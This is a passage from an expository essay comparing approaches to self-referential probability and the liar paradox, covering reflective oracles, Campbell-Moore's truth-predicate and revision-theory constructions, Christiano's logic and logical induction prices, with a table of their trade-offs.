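The oracle can also be certain of something false within its domain. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* imagines an endless line of agents who want somebody to press a button, each of whom can leave the job to a later one. A reflective oracle must treat it as certain that the button gets pressed at or after each agent's turn, yet it is consistent for no agent ever to press it. The post notes that Christiano's logic has the same problem. In both cases, "some agent presses the button" has probability 1 while every instance can have probability 0, which violates the Gaifman condition.

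### Ranges and frequencies

Philosophers have worked on the same problem with tools from the theory of truth. In *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, Catrin Campbell-Moore adapts a construction by Saul Kripke, who built up the set of true sentences in stages and left some sentences, such as the liar, without a truth value. In Campbell-Moore's version, some sentences about their own probability get only a range of probabilities, which can be as wide as 0 to 1.

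Campbell-Moore also argues for stating principles about self-knowledge with a truth predicate. The principle "if φ has probability at least r, then it is certain that φ has probability at least r" would instead begin "if it is true that φ has probability at least r". The two versions differ only for sentences to which the truth predicate assigns no truth value, which are the ones that cause the paradox. This change keeps introspection as a general principle, which Christiano's logic can't do, but it relies on an incomplete notion of truth.

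*Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth* (Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2019) starts from a theory that repeatedly revises its guesses about which sentences are true. The liar sentence says that it is not true, so if one guess counts it as true, the next counts it as false, and the one after that counts it as true again. A sentence's probability depends on how often the guesses count it as true, so the liar sentence gets 1/2.

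They can also secure a principle they call Probabilistic Convention T, on which the probability of φ equals the probability that φ is true. Tarski required more than this, since he wanted "φ is true" and φ to agree in every case. For the liar they never agree, because exactly one of them holds at every stage. But each holds half the time, so their probabilities are equal. Averaging over the stages hides this disagreement. A price of 80 cents for a series of dated liar sentences could likewise be said to average over sentences that are each simply true or false.

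### What each approach gives up

The approaches can be compared by the value they give to a liar sentence with a threshold of 1/2.

| Approach | Value of the liar sentence | What it gives up | Where the undefinable part lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices on a given day | near 50 cents, until PA settles it | coherence on any day | in where the prices are heading |
| Limiting prices | any fraction the builder chooses | truth in the limit | in sentences about the limit |
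| Christiano's symbol Pr | exactly 1/2 | exactness and computability | in the gap between Pr and the real probability |
| Reflective oracles | a random answer | computability and a unique answer | at the thresholds, and in the choice of oracle |

Only the first row describes something a computer can run. Its guarantees are the weakest, because they cover sequences of sentences and set no deadlines. The last two approaches describe themselves better, but only when they use their own symbol or their own oracle. Arithmetic can define some versions of each without that symbol or oracle, and each of these versions has a liar sentence that it gets wrong or leaves at 1/2.

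### Whether an error in the limit costs anything

The defense of logical induction against Mercier and colleagues applies here too. A reasoner uses each day's prices and never holds its limiting beliefs, so an error that exists only in the limit never affects a decision. Abram Demski had a similar idea in his 2009 mailing-list post *self-referential probability theory*. Tarski's theorem leads to a hierarchy of languages, each of which can define truth for the one below. Demski suggested that a system with probabilities about itself might climb this hierarchy indefinitely by learning, without getting stuck at one level or needing to finish.

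This defense is convincing for decidable sentences, such as claims about a digit of π, because the error on λ doesn't make their prices worse.

One rejoinder is that prices count as probabilities only because they belong to a sequence that obeys the laws of probability in the limit. The prices on any given day break those laws, and they need not be sensible for any particular sentence. On this view, if the limit is unreliable, so is the claim that the daily prices are degrees of belief.

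This rejoinder goes too far, because prices on late days already come close to obeying the probability laws for whole series of sentences, such as the ten claims about each digit of π, and traders enforce this without reference to any limit. But the rejoinder is persuasive for a single independent sentence. The main guarantees for its price are that it converges, stays away from $0 and $1, and fits with the limiting prices of other sentences. A defender who relies on these guarantees to call the price of Con(PA) a belief can't also dismiss the limit for λ.

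It is harder to say how much the error on λ matters. A market can also be wrong about Con(PA), but an anchor can correct that error, while no anchor can correct the one on λ. But λ is about one market's program, and other markets can price it correctly. The error mainly affects a reasoner trying to predict its own eventual beliefs. If a market expects λ to keep its price on each computable date but also expects that price to collapse eventually, it can't reliably predict what it will believe in the end, even though its predictions for those dates may be nearly perfect.
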